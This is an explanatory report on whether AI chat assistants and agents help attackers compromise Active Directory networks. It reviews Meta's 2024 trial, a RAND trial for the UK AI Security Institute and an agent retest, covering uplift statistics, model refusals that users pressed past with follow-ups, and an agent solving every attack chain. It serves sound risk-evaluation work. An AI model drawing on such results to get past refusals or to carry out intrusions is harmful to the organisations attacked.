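# Do commercial chat assistants help attackers break into Windows Active Directory networks?

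## What Active Directory is and what counts as meaningful uplift

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory service. Most company networks use it to store records of their accounts, computers and permissions, and to check every login. Microsoft released it in 1999, and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2024) describes it as the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks worldwide. An intruder who takes over Active Directory can usually control the organisation's network.

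General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can discuss Active Directory. Security researchers, AI companies and governments have therefore tried to find out whether the assistants make attacks on Active Directory networks easier, faster or possible for more people, sometimes through trials with human participants. Their answers differ, partly because they have used "uplift" to describe different comparisons.

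### Accounts, permissions and the domain administrator

An account in Active Directory represents a person or a computer, and some accounts exist only so that a program can log in. Microsoft advises administrators to put accounts into groups, so that they can give the whole finance department access to a shared folder at once instead of one employee at a time. Accounts, groups and machines belong to a domain, the part of the network that one directory covers. A large organisation may link several domains into what Microsoft calls a forest.

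A server that runs the directory is called a domain controller. When an employee logs in, a domain controller checks the password. Most domains have several, and according to Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview*, each holds a complete copy of the directory information for its domain and passes every change on to the others. This keeps logins working when one server fails, but it also means an intruder needs to compromise only one domain controller to get the directory information for the whole domain.

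Every object in the directory, such as a user account, has a list of who may read it and who may change it. Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a reference guide to privileged accounts, explains that ordinary users can by default read much of the directory but change only a small part of it. A junior employee's account may therefore reveal a lot about how the network is organized while giving almost no control over it.

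These limits do not apply to domain administrators, who belong to a group called Domain Admins. By default, that group has local administrator rights on every computer in the domain, so one account has full rights over the receptionist's laptop, the payroll server and the domain controllers. A permission list cannot block such an account for long, because the administrator still has the right to take ownership of the object and rewrite the list. Microsoft therefore does not expect restrictions on these accounts to work, and advises organisations to keep them out of daily use. Two related groups have formally different powers, one of them over the whole forest, but Microsoft treats all three as equivalent because a member of any one can gain membership of the others.

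Intruders with this level of access can reach beyond the directory to email servers, file servers and business applications, as the NSA warns, and can alter the directory so that they can return later, even where the organisation requires a second proof of identity at login. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* (2024), blames the system's exposure on permissive default settings, complex permissions, support for outdated protocols and a shortage of diagnostic tools. The international guidance it announced covers 17 common techniques and the defences against them. Much of what an assistant could tell an attacker about Active Directory is therefore already published, which matters for any estimate of what the assistant adds.

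### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which it arranges by what the attacker is trying to achieve. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) count 15 such aims for company networks in the current edition. Six stages cover most of the ground:

1. Entry: the attacker gets into the network through one machine or one account.
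2. Looking around: the attacker works out which machines, accounts and connections the network contains.
3. Obtaining credentials: the attacker steals account names and passwords.
4. Gaining privileges: the attacker acquires higher permissions than those of the account they came in with.
5. Moving between machines: the attacker extends their access from one computer to others.
6. Reaching the goal: the attacker steals data, or damages or shuts down the systems that the organisation depends on.

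In real intrusions, attackers seldom work through this list just once, in order. Each new machine may hold new credentials, so an attacker can repeat the middle stages many times before becoming a domain administrator. Most tests treat that status as the end point, though for the attacker it is a means to the goal.

Many tests also skip the initial break-in. In these "assumed breach" tests, the attacker starts inside the network. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) explains that professional testers do this because they assume an attacker will get in eventually, so it is more efficient to spend the time on what happens afterwards. A good result in such a test doesn't show whether the person or model could have broken in.

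### Assistant, agent and harness

A chat assistant gives advice, and the user describes the situation, decides whether to trust the reply, carries out the step and reports what happened. The outcome depends on the user as well as the assistant, because a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

An agent is a model that runs commands itself, reads the results and chooses the next step. The person may only need to state the goal and restart the program when it hangs.

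Every agent needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and working loop. Some harnesses are general products, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which any customer can install. Others are purpose-built, meaning that specialists design them for one kind of task and include suitable tools and instructions. Success in a purpose-built harness is partly due to those specialists, so it does not show what a subscriber would get from an ordinary chat window.

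Happe and Cito illustrate the difference by comparing their prototype with PentestGPT, an earlier system. In PentestGPT, the model planned and suggested steps, while a human operator entered each command and could correct the model's mistakes. Their prototype also used a language model to plan, but it carried out the plan on the network without a human operator. A mistake that a competent operator would have easily fixed could therefore stop the attempt, but if the model could recover from its own mistakes, it no longer needed such an operator.

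Evidence about chatbots that advise people can be very misleading about agents that act themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on 2026 models solved every challenge that people had attempted with 2025 chatbots, including those that nearly every participant had failed. The models had also improved between the two tests, so the change from advising to acting does not explain the whole gap.

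### Uplift, speed-up and the comparison group

Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what a person achieves, and speed-up is the corresponding figure for time:

*uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI*

*speed-up = time without AI ÷ time with AI*

If 30 percent of participants finish a task with an assistant and 10 percent finish without one, the uplift is 20 percentage points. If the task takes six hours without the assistant and two hours with it, the speed-up is 3. An uplift below zero, or a speed-up below 1, means the assistant hindered the participants. This does happen. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that volunteers with AI received invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused them considerably.

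Uplift can also be calculated as a ratio rather than a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. By that measure, a rise from 1 to 3 percent and a rise from 30 to 90 percent are both threefold, although the first is 2 percentage points and the second is 60. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the starting rate.

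Comparisons of speed can also mislead, because researchers can time only the people who finish. If an assistant helps weaker participants finish, their slow times count toward the AI group's average, while similar participants in the other group fail and are left out of that group's average. The assistant may then seem to save less time because it helped more people succeed.

Some specialists would rather drop the word "uplift". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" and points out that AI companies do not agree on what "uplift" means. OpenAI, for example, has used it for one model's improvement over another, with no human participants. The guidelines also distinguish the effect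 of being offered an assistant from the effect of using it. If half the AI group ignores the assistant, a trial may find a small effect of access even if those who used it gained a lot.

The larger difficulty is that "without AI" can describe several quite different people. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 40 percent of beginners complete an exercise with a current assistant.

| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift from the current assistant |
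|---|---|---|
| No help | 5% | 35 points |
| A search engine | 15% | 25 points |
| A search engine and existing attack tools | 25% | 15 points |
| Last year's assistant | 38% | 2 points |

All four uplift figures are correct, and speed-up also varies with the comparison used. Comparing the assistant with no help overstates its effect, because attackers already have the internet. A company deciding whether to release a new model may care most about the bottom row, whereas someone asking what assistants as a whole have changed needs one of the rows above it. Estimates of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could already do by other means, also depend on the choice of comparison.

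A control group without AI help is hard to assemble. Researchers often let the control group use the internet, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now contain AI themselves. Participants can also consult a commercial assistant at home. Either kind of AI use would tend to make a helpful assistant look less helpful than it is.

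### More capable attackers, or more attacks

Success rates and completion times are relevant to different dangers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. It puts new risks from autonomous systems in a separate category, e.g. agents that gather information on targets or deceive people without a human operator. For these risks, what can happen with little human involvement matters more than how much a person's performance improves.

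A chat assistant may greatly increase an experienced criminal group's throughput without giving it any new capability. A beginner who uses one to complete an intrusion that was previously out of reach has gained capability, even if it took all week.

Both kinds of gain depend on where in the attack the help arrives, so Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers. If an attack has five independent stages that must all succeed, and four of them succeed 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 7 percent of the time. Raising the weak stage to 50 percent raises the total to about 33 percent. Making the other four stages certain to succeed instead raises it only to 10 percent. Similarly, an assistant that triples the speed of a stage that takes a fifth of the total time makes the whole attack only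 about 1.15 times as fast.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale. That conclusion is now dated because they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model that solved 11 of 50 challenges. Their distinction between added speed or scale and other kinds of help has held up better.

### Four readings of "meaningful"

Policy documents often use "meaningful" or "material" as the test for uplift without defining the word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for setting its threshold for dangerous cyber capability at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools without giving a figure for what counts as material. At least four interpretations are in use.

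In the statistical sense, uplift is meaningful if it is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers calculate the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the AI had no effect, and by convention accept a result when that probability is below 5 percent; *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5 percent for novel claims. The fewer the participants, the larger the difference must be to meet the threshold. The median size of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110 people. With 55 people in each group and success rates around 20 percent, a difference has to reach roughly 15 percentage points to meet the 5 percent threshold. A smaller study can easily miss a real effect, so a result that is not significant does not show that the AI had no effect.

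Practical importance is a separate question, because a very large trial can detect a difference too small to matter. The smallest difference that matters depends on the task, the cost of the help and the number of people who will use it. Under the guidelines, researchers should set that threshold before they see the data, which is sensible because it is easy to make a disappointing result look impressive afterwards.

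In a third sense, uplift is meaningful if people can now carry out an attack that they could not carry out before. An average may not show this if beginners gain a lot and experts gain nothing. By the guidelines' estimate, testing for a difference between the two groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for the overall effect.

The remaining interpretation of uplift is an increase in real harm, meaning more intrusions or worse ones. No trial of this kind measures that directly. The harm depends on whether attackers can get the model and choose to use it, and on what defenders do in the meantime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* predicts more successful attacks as AI improves, but it assumes that defences stay as they are and that attackers have access to such AI.

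Uplift can be large enough to matter in practice without being statistically significant. Suppose forty beginners each have a day to become domain administrator on an undefended practice network. Twenty have a chat assistant and a search engine, and six of them succeed. The other twenty have only the search engine, and two succeed. Most people would consider the uplift of 20 percentage points important in practice, but it isn't statistically significant. If the assistant made no difference, nearly a quarter of such trials would still show a gap at least that wide in one direction or the other. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a real trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, they report an 18-point gain for novices on their easiest challenge, though their uplift estimates were generally not statistically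 significant.

The assistant in the invented case also did not make an otherwise impossible attack possible, since two beginners succeeded without it. Whether it would change real harm is unknown, because the defenders of a real network might have quickly expelled all eight successful beginners. A second invented trial could use 6,000 professional testers, half of them with the assistant, of whom 82 percent succeed with it and 79 percent without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one trial in 200, so the result is statistically solid even by the stricter standard. However, the gain is only 3 percentage points, and most of these testers could already do the job without the assistant.

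## Meta's 2024 trial: 62 employees with and without a chat assistant

The first published trial of a chat assistant as a hacking aid appears to date from July 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3 405B model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees tried to take over practice computers, first with only a search engine and then with the model as well. The closest earlier work it cites is a single security test that used ChatGPT 3.5.

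The model is now long out of date. Sperisen and colleagues found that by 2026 agents had overtaken the chatbots of 2025, and the model in Meta's trial is older than those. The trial is still a useful example of how hard uplift is to measure, because Wan and colleagues published far more detail than usual. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that companies often don't report even whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

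### How the trial worked

Meta advertised in internal interest groups, and 141 people volunteered. Of these, 97 were eligible, 85 booked a session and 62 completed both parts. The researchers classed 31 of them as experts because they reported experience such as professional security testing, hacking competitions or specialist certificates. The other 31 counted as novices, but they were technical staff who already knew how to use a Linux command line, so they started with more skill than many would-be attackers would have.

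Each participant spent an hour attacking one machine with a search engine and was not allowed to use language models. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour on a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3 405B in a chat window. Meta supplied an unmoderated version, so the trial did not measure the effect of a provider's filters. The model had no connection to the target, and participants had to copy text between the chat and their own terminal. They received no guidance on how much to use the model.

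The two targets were Linux machines from Hack The Box, a service that hosts practice machines for legal hacking. Most users had rated them among the service's easiest. The goal was full control of the machine, and the researchers divided the work into four phases: finding out what services the machine was running, identifying a possible way in, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead checked their claims against a record of what they had typed.

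A random half of each group attacked one machine first, and the rest started with the other machine, so a difference in difficulty between the machines could not be mistaken for an effect of the model.

### Small differences, none of them significant

The 31 novices had four phases each and completed 32 of a possible 124 in the first hour (about 26 percent) and 39 in the second (about 31 percent). This 22 percent increase amounts to roughly one extra phase for every four or five people. None of them gained full control of a machine in either hour.

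Novices who completed the same phase in both hours were on average 9 minutes 12 seconds faster in the second. This average excludes phases that a novice completed only with the model, where help arguably matters most. But Wan and colleagues thought the phases novices completed faster would not have taken them much longer without the model.

Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases in the second hour, and saved 1 minute 44 seconds on each phase they completed both times.

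The researchers compared how quickly participants got through the phases in each hour and found no statistically significant difference for novices or experts. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about 34 percent of the time, and one at least as large as the experts' about 75 percent of the time, both well above the 5 percent threshold for significance.

### The model always came second

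Comparing people with themselves has a real advantage when volunteers are scarce. A talented participant is talented in both hours, so differences in skill between people do not distort the comparison. However, something else may change between the first hour and the second:

*observed change = effect of the model + effect of working second*

*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary study of music and concentration. If everyone solves one set of problems in silence and then another with music, they may do better the second time because they know the format, or worse because they are tired. The researcher cannot separate either effect from that of the music.

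Meta's trial has the same flaw. The novices' seven extra phases could be three from the model plus four from practice, ten from practice minus three because the model wasted people's time, or twelve from the model minus five because people were tired. The totals fit all three explanations equally well. Randomising the order of the machines does not help, because participants always had the model for the second machine.

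Wan and colleagues list many of the conditions that could have distorted the result but do not estimate the size of the effects. The likely directions of these effects are below.

| Condition | Likely effect on the model's apparent benefit |
|---|---|
| Participants could reuse techniques from the first hour | Raises it |
| The short break left them warmed up for the second hour | Raises it |
| Some early sessions overran, so the second hour could clash with meetings | Lowers it |
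| One participant let the model finish its replies for the observers' sake | Lowers it |
| An outage postponed the second hour for seven experts | Unclear: they were more rested but less warmed up |
| Participants knew that researchers were observing them | Unclear |
| Participants timed themselves | Unclear, although the study lead corrected false completions |

Slow replies could have made the model look less useful in so short a test. One reply that Wan and colleagues reproduce took 37 seconds to generate, and twenty that slow would take up about 12 minutes of the hour. Tiredness, which is not on their list, would have the same effect. Practice probably helped the novices more than the experts, who had less to learn from an easy machine. That could explain why only the novices completed more phases in the second hour, even if the model was no more useful to them than to the experts.

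The usual remedy is to have half the participants use the assistant first. If working second improves everyone's results by the same amount, it raises the assisted results for half the participants and the unassisted results for the other half, so the effect cancels out. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025), a study of programmers, used four groups to cover every combination of task order and tool order, with a 15-minute break between tasks.

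Ho and Min warn that this may not work, because what people carry over can depend on which condition came first. Someone who learns a technique from the assistant in the first hour can still use it without the assistant in the second. The "without AI" results would then include some help from AI, and the uplift would look too small. Separate groups avoid this problem, and Aguirre and colleagues later used them in a larger randomised trial.

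### "No significant uplift" is not "no uplift"

Wan and colleagues concluded that the model gave no statistically significant uplift over search engines, but it may still have helped. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can never provide evidence that there is no effect. *Replication of null results* notes that a non-significant result is more ambiguous the less likely the study was to detect a real effect.

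Wan and colleagues write that Meta's trial had fewer participants than they wanted, because proctors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts were limited, and that it could detect only large effects. A rough calculation from the novices' totals gives a 95 percent range from about 24 percent fewer completed phases in the second hour, a considerable hindrance, to about 94 percent more. The range is approximate because the calculation treats completed phases as independent events, although they were not really independent. It also does not account for the order of the two hours.

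An equivalence test can show that an assistant makes no important difference. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether their data rule out any effect that large or larger. If Meta had chosen a 30 percent gain, 62 people working for two hours each would have been too few to rule it out.

The technical appendix to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* rightly accepts that the novices' gain could be due to the model, chance or unmeasured bias, but the main text calls the uplift "negligible" for both groups. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's general paper on the model, refers to "insignificant uplift". This fits the evidence only if "insignificant" means that the test could not distinguish the effect from chance, rather than that the effect was small.

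Meta tested only two easy machines, which also limits the result. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on others. Another expected people new to generative AI to gain little at first and more after six months of practice. Meta's participants had one hour, and Wan and colleagues do not report how familiar the participants were with such tools.

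### Good general advice, weak on specific exploits

One expert participant thought the model was good at weighing up possible next steps but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". An exploit is a way to take advantage of a particular flaw, and it usually has to match the target's software closely. Experts probably need more help with these details than with the general plan, so advice that is sound only in outline is of limited use to them. Another expert complained that the model often slowed the work down by trying to be too helpful.

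The novices were more positive about the model than the experts. In the survey after each session, 22 of the 31 novices said that it had reduced the mental effort of the phases they completed, compared with 13 of the 31 experts. The novices' answer to this question was the only favourable survey result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Twenty-two novices and 17 experts also felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the experts found the model's suggestions relevant. In the text, 42 percent answered "about half the time" or more, but the answers in the table add up to 61 percent.

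These opinions are poor evidence of uplift. Wan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the time each person saved and how much that person thought the model had helped them reach their goals. Reduced effort may still matter outside a one-hour test if it keeps a beginner from giving up.

### The model alone against a Windows server

Meta also tested whether models could carry out an attack without a person. The target was a Windows server with near-default settings and a few changes that made a break-in possible, such as an account with an easily guessed password. The researchers also gave the models five leaked logins, one of which was genuine.

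In the basic harness, a model wrote a command, and the software ran it on a separate attacking machine and returned the output, for 100 rounds. Of the 85 runs, 23 used Llama 3 405B, 20 used a smaller Llama model, 22 used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 20 used Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

None of the runs produced a successful exploit. The models were good at identifying the services running on the server but generally could not use that information to gain access. The smaller Llama model completed more than half of the simplest tasks, and both Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes managed to move files across the network, which the researchers counted as part of a later stage. No model completed any of the tasks in the highest risk category. Three language models jointly scored the transcripts, and Wan and colleagues note that such a judge had sometimes credited successes that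 had not happened. Such errors would make the attacking models look better, so they cannot explain the failures.

The basic harness may have considerably understated what the models could do. The researchers did not ask the models to plan or to check their own work, and they acknowledge that a skilled attacker who invested in better software or further training might do better. They also cite work at Google in which a better harness improved scores on an earlier version of Meta's benchmark by up to 20 times. The 85 runs are therefore evidence about how 2024 models perform in a minimal setup.

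The target was a single Windows server, not an Active Directory network. It had its own local accounts, and Wan and colleagues describe no domain controller or other company computers. An attacker who took it over would have had no domain administrator account to aim for and no other computers to break into. The researchers based their list of tasks on reports about real ransomware groups, so it included some that make sense only inside a domain, such as creating a new domain account. Even a highly capable attacker would have failed those tasks on the network they describe.

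## The RAND trial of 157 people, and the same challenges given to agents

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. RAND put people with and without AI into separate groups, whereas Wan and colleagues had tested the same Meta volunteers with and without it.

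Aguirre and colleagues published the results on 28 May 2026. They found little evidence that chat assistants helped people complete whole attacks. Four weeks later Sperisen and colleagues, who had all worked on the trial, reported that an agent had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

### Participants and challenges

The 157 participants worked on network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers tested them on three attack chains, two of them harder than the third. Each chain contained a series of questions to measure how far people got as well as whether they finished. Participants had eight hours for the harder chains.

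The published results cover two skill levels, novices and "technical participants". Some of the technical participants had cybersecurity backgrounds, but RAND was studying attackers below the level of expert researchers. The trial therefore doesn't show whether an assistant would help a professional.

RAND picked half of the participants at random to get access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it. Talented or unusually determined people should therefore have ended up in both halves in similar numbers.

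The AI group used five models: o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, several months after o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. RAND's public summary gives no results for individual models, so the best one could have had a larger effect than the average.

The summary does not mention whether the control groups had a search engine, so the results may overstate what an assistant adds to ordinary web research.

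The summary also doesn't mention Active Directory or Windows domains. The trial's topics do overlap with an attack on a company network, where an intruder has to navigate the network and exploit individual machines. But someone could do both without understanding how a directory's groups and permissions work. The trial is therefore indirect evidence about Active Directory, though it does show how much chat assistants helped non-experts with multi-stage attacks.

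### Almost nobody finished the harder chains

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed-up among those who finished a challenge | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues describe the uplift in completing whole chains as generally not statistically significant. The summary doesn't include the completion rates behind the two gains, the number of people in each tier, or confidence intervals (the ranges of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well), so readers can't tell from it how close the novices' 18-point gain came to significance.

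An invented example gives an idea of how much uncertainty to expect. Suppose that 40 novices have an assistant and 40 do not. Of those without it, 30 percent finish a chain, and of those with it, 48 percent do, a gain of 18 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves such a gain away from its true value, is:

*standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points*

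A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 points, to either side of the measured gain, so it runs from roughly −3 to +39 points. Within that range, the assistant could do anything from slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their success rate.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the assistant in the example truly added 18 points, a trial with 40 people per group would produce a significant result less than 40 percent of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which would take about 114 novices per group, or 228 in total, compared with the 157 people in RAND's trial. Detecting a true gain of 5 points, from 48 to 53 percent, at the same power would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

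RAND's groups may have been close to the size in the example, because 157 people divided equally among two tiers and two conditions makes about 39 per group. Combining the tiers would help, but might not help enough. With about 78 people in each condition and middling success rates, the gap would have to be roughly 15 points to be significant, and gains of 18 and 5 points would average only 11.5 if the tiers were of equal size.

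The results on the harder chains are more informative, even though they look like a failed test. The uplift can't be larger than the success rate of the people who had AI. If two of the 78 people with assistants had finished a harder chain, the true success rate for such people would probably be below about 9 percent. The assistant would then probably have added no more than about 9 points, whatever happened in the control group.

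The trial is fairly good evidence that the chat assistants of 2025 did not let most non-experts complete such attacks in eight hours. It doesn't rule out a small effect that would matter if many people tried. An assistant that raised the success rate from 0.5 to 2 percent would quadruple the number of successful attackers, and a trial of this size would almost certainly miss the increase.

### Did novices gain more than technical participants?

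Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies in which AI helps weaker performers most and so narrows their gap with stronger ones. Meta's trial had a similar pattern, although practice could explain it there.

RAND's trial offers only weak evidence of skill-levelling, because a comparison of two gains combines the uncertainty in both. If the invented trial also had 80 technical participants, and 60 percent of those without the assistant finished compared with 65 percent of those with it, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger than theirs. But the 95 percent interval for that difference would run from about −17 to +43, so the true gain could easily be larger for the technical participants.

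The comparison also depends on how often each tier succeeds without help. If 85 percent of technical participants can finish the easiest chain unaided, an assistant can raise that rate by at most 15 percentage points. A rise from 85 to 90 percent would eliminate a third of their failures, while a rise from 10 to 28 percent among novices, though larger in percentage points, would eliminate only a fifth of theirs.

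Experience with AI may matter as much as experience with hacking. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 contestants in a university capture-the-flag competition. Those who knew little about such competitions but had often used AI for security problems scored competitively, while others with moderate knowledge of the subject and little experience with AI solved few challenges. The study was observational, so some other trait of the experienced AI users may explain their results. Still, a trial that sorts people only by technical skill could miss a large difference among people in the same tier.

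The speed-ups in RAND's trial were not statistically significant either. They cover only people who finished, so the novices' speed-up of 2.2 could understate the benefit. For example, 12 novices might finish unaided in an average of five hours. With an assistant, 12 similar novices might finish in two hours, and seven weaker ones who would otherwise have failed might finish in five. The average with AI would then be about 3.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.6, although the assistant made the stronger novices 2.5 times as fast.

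A time limit can have a similar effect. A person who would have needed nine hours without AI counts as a failure after eight, so the control group's average leaves out their slow time. But if only a few novices finished, one or two unusually quick people could account for much of the 2.2 figure.

### Help with getting started

The novices' gains were largest on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the assistant gave people some basic skills, some motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task in the chain.

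The two kinds of help can lead to the same number of completed attacks. In the invented figures below, 100 novices attempt four questions and have to answer each one before going on to the next. Without an assistant, 60 percent answer the first question, and 80 percent of those who reach each later question answer it. Onboarding help raises only the first rate, from 60 to 90 percent. Execution help makes people about 11 percent more likely to answer each question they reach.

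| Novices who have answered | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 48 | 38 | 31 |
| Onboarding help | 90 | 72 | 58 | 46 |
| Execution help | 66 | 59 | 52 | 46 |

Onboarding help and execution help each add 15 successful novices. With onboarding help, the gap is 30 people at the first question and then shrinks, while with execution help it starts at 6 and grows. RAND's results looked more like the onboarding pattern.

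That doesn't prove the assistants were useless later in the chain. If almost nobody reaches the last questions, people with and without an assistant can't differ much on them. Comparing only the people who reached a given question would introduce a bias. An assistant that gets weaker novices past the first question leaves them facing the second, where they are more likely to fail than the stronger novices who got there unaided. The assistant could then appear to make no difference on the second question even if it was helping everyone who used it.

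The results are harder to apply to real attackers because their motivation may differ. A volunteer with nothing at stake may give up after a confusing half hour, and an assistant that prevents this will raise the completion rate. A criminal who expects to be paid may not need the encouragement. Persistence could still matter a lot for hobbyists and beginners, and Aguirre and colleagues advise company security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

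In an Active Directory network, an assistant that helped only with getting started would bring more beginners to the middle of the attack, where they have to obtain credentials and gain privileges, but it would not make them better at those stages. If most beginners fail there, the number who become domain administrator might hardly change. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies concentrate on such bottlenecks.

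### Half of the AI users met refusals

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse at least one query. Of these people, 40 percent needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient. They were one in five of all participants with AI access, or about 16 people if 78 had access.

Unlike Meta, RAND therefore measured the effect of assistants with their safeguards in place. The uplift might have been larger without those safeguards.

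The size of that effect is hard to work out from the published figures. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who use an assistant more have more chances to be refused. Those who were refused may also be the most determined participants, or the ones who got far enough to ask about the more sensitive stages. Refusals could then be associated with better results even if they slowed everyone down. A trial could measure the effect by randomly giving some participants a version of the same model without safeguards.

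The summary also leaves out how many people gave up after a refusal and how many eventually got a useful answer. Refusals affect the speed-up if they only delay people, and the completion rate if they make people give up.

### The same challenges with Claude Code

For the retest, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the usage fees totaled less than $20. The researchers used straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they had to step in only when processes hung.

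The agent solved every challenge, so refusals did not stop it. Almost none of the trial's participants had finished the harder chains, even with eight hours and an assistant.

The summary does not give the number of attempts per challenge, so the agent's reliability is hard to judge. If it had succeeded in all of three attempts, its true success rate could still be as low as about 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even that would be far above the rate at which people completed the harder chains.

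In the retest, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real networks, where an agent might exploit what an earlier intruder left behind if the organisation has only partly cleaned up. This could also make it harder to establish who was responsible for an attack. Because the model did not do the whole task itself, at least one of the recorded times or costs may be too low. The summary does not identify the run or give its time without the head start.

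### Newer models and agents arrived together

The retest used newer models than the trial, and they worked as agents instead of advising a person through chat. Separating the effects of these two changes would require testing all four combinations of older or newer models with chat or agent use, and RAND tested two.

| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | RAND's trial: almost nobody finished the harder chains | Not tested |
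| Models of 2026 | Not tested | RAND's retest: every challenge solved |

Even with all four results, there might be no single answer to how much each change contributed. In an invented example, the success rate is 5 percent with an old model in chat, 20 percent with a new model in chat, 30 percent with an old model as an agent and 95 percent with a new model as an agent. The new model adds 15 points in chat but 65 as an agent. Switching from chat to an agent adds 25 points with the old model and 75 with the new one. Of the 90-point total improvement, 50 points come only from combining the two changes.

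The competition that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that models and harnesses interact in this way. It lasted 24 hours and had 17 new challenges, so neither people nor models could have found the solutions online beforehand. During the competition, the researchers ran four agent harnesses on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. All the harnesses did similarly badly with the weaker models. Other combinations of model and harness differed sharply, and the best harnesses could plan over a long task and supported interactive tools well.

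The strongest combination scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and cost $96.32 in usage fees. The human teams also had access to AI, so the result does not compare people with machines. Tang and colleagues attribute many of the teams' failures to poor prompts and missing context rather than to the models' reasoning. In 2,299 chat messages, they found that novices tended to write vague prompts and less expert users often repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. An agent avoids much of this difficulty because it chooses its own next step and reads the results directly.

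The same problem may have held back RAND's participants. A novice has to describe the state of an unfamiliar machine to a chat assistant, and even a very good model may give bad advice if the description leaves out something important. If so, the switch to agents would be a large part of the explanation. However, the competition covered subjects such as cryptography, forensics and web security, and most of its challenges were separate puzzles rather than stages of one long attack.

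Evidence from biology also suggests that newer models would have done better as chat assistants. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given novices incorrect advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. More accurate advice might not have helped more people finish the laboratory work, and hacking is a different task. But the finding suggests that chat trials with 2025 models can become out of date even if people never switch to agents.

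Models can also improve between official releases. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, completed a simulated network that no model had completed before. Comparing "2025 models" with "2026 models" therefore omits important details, such as the exact version.

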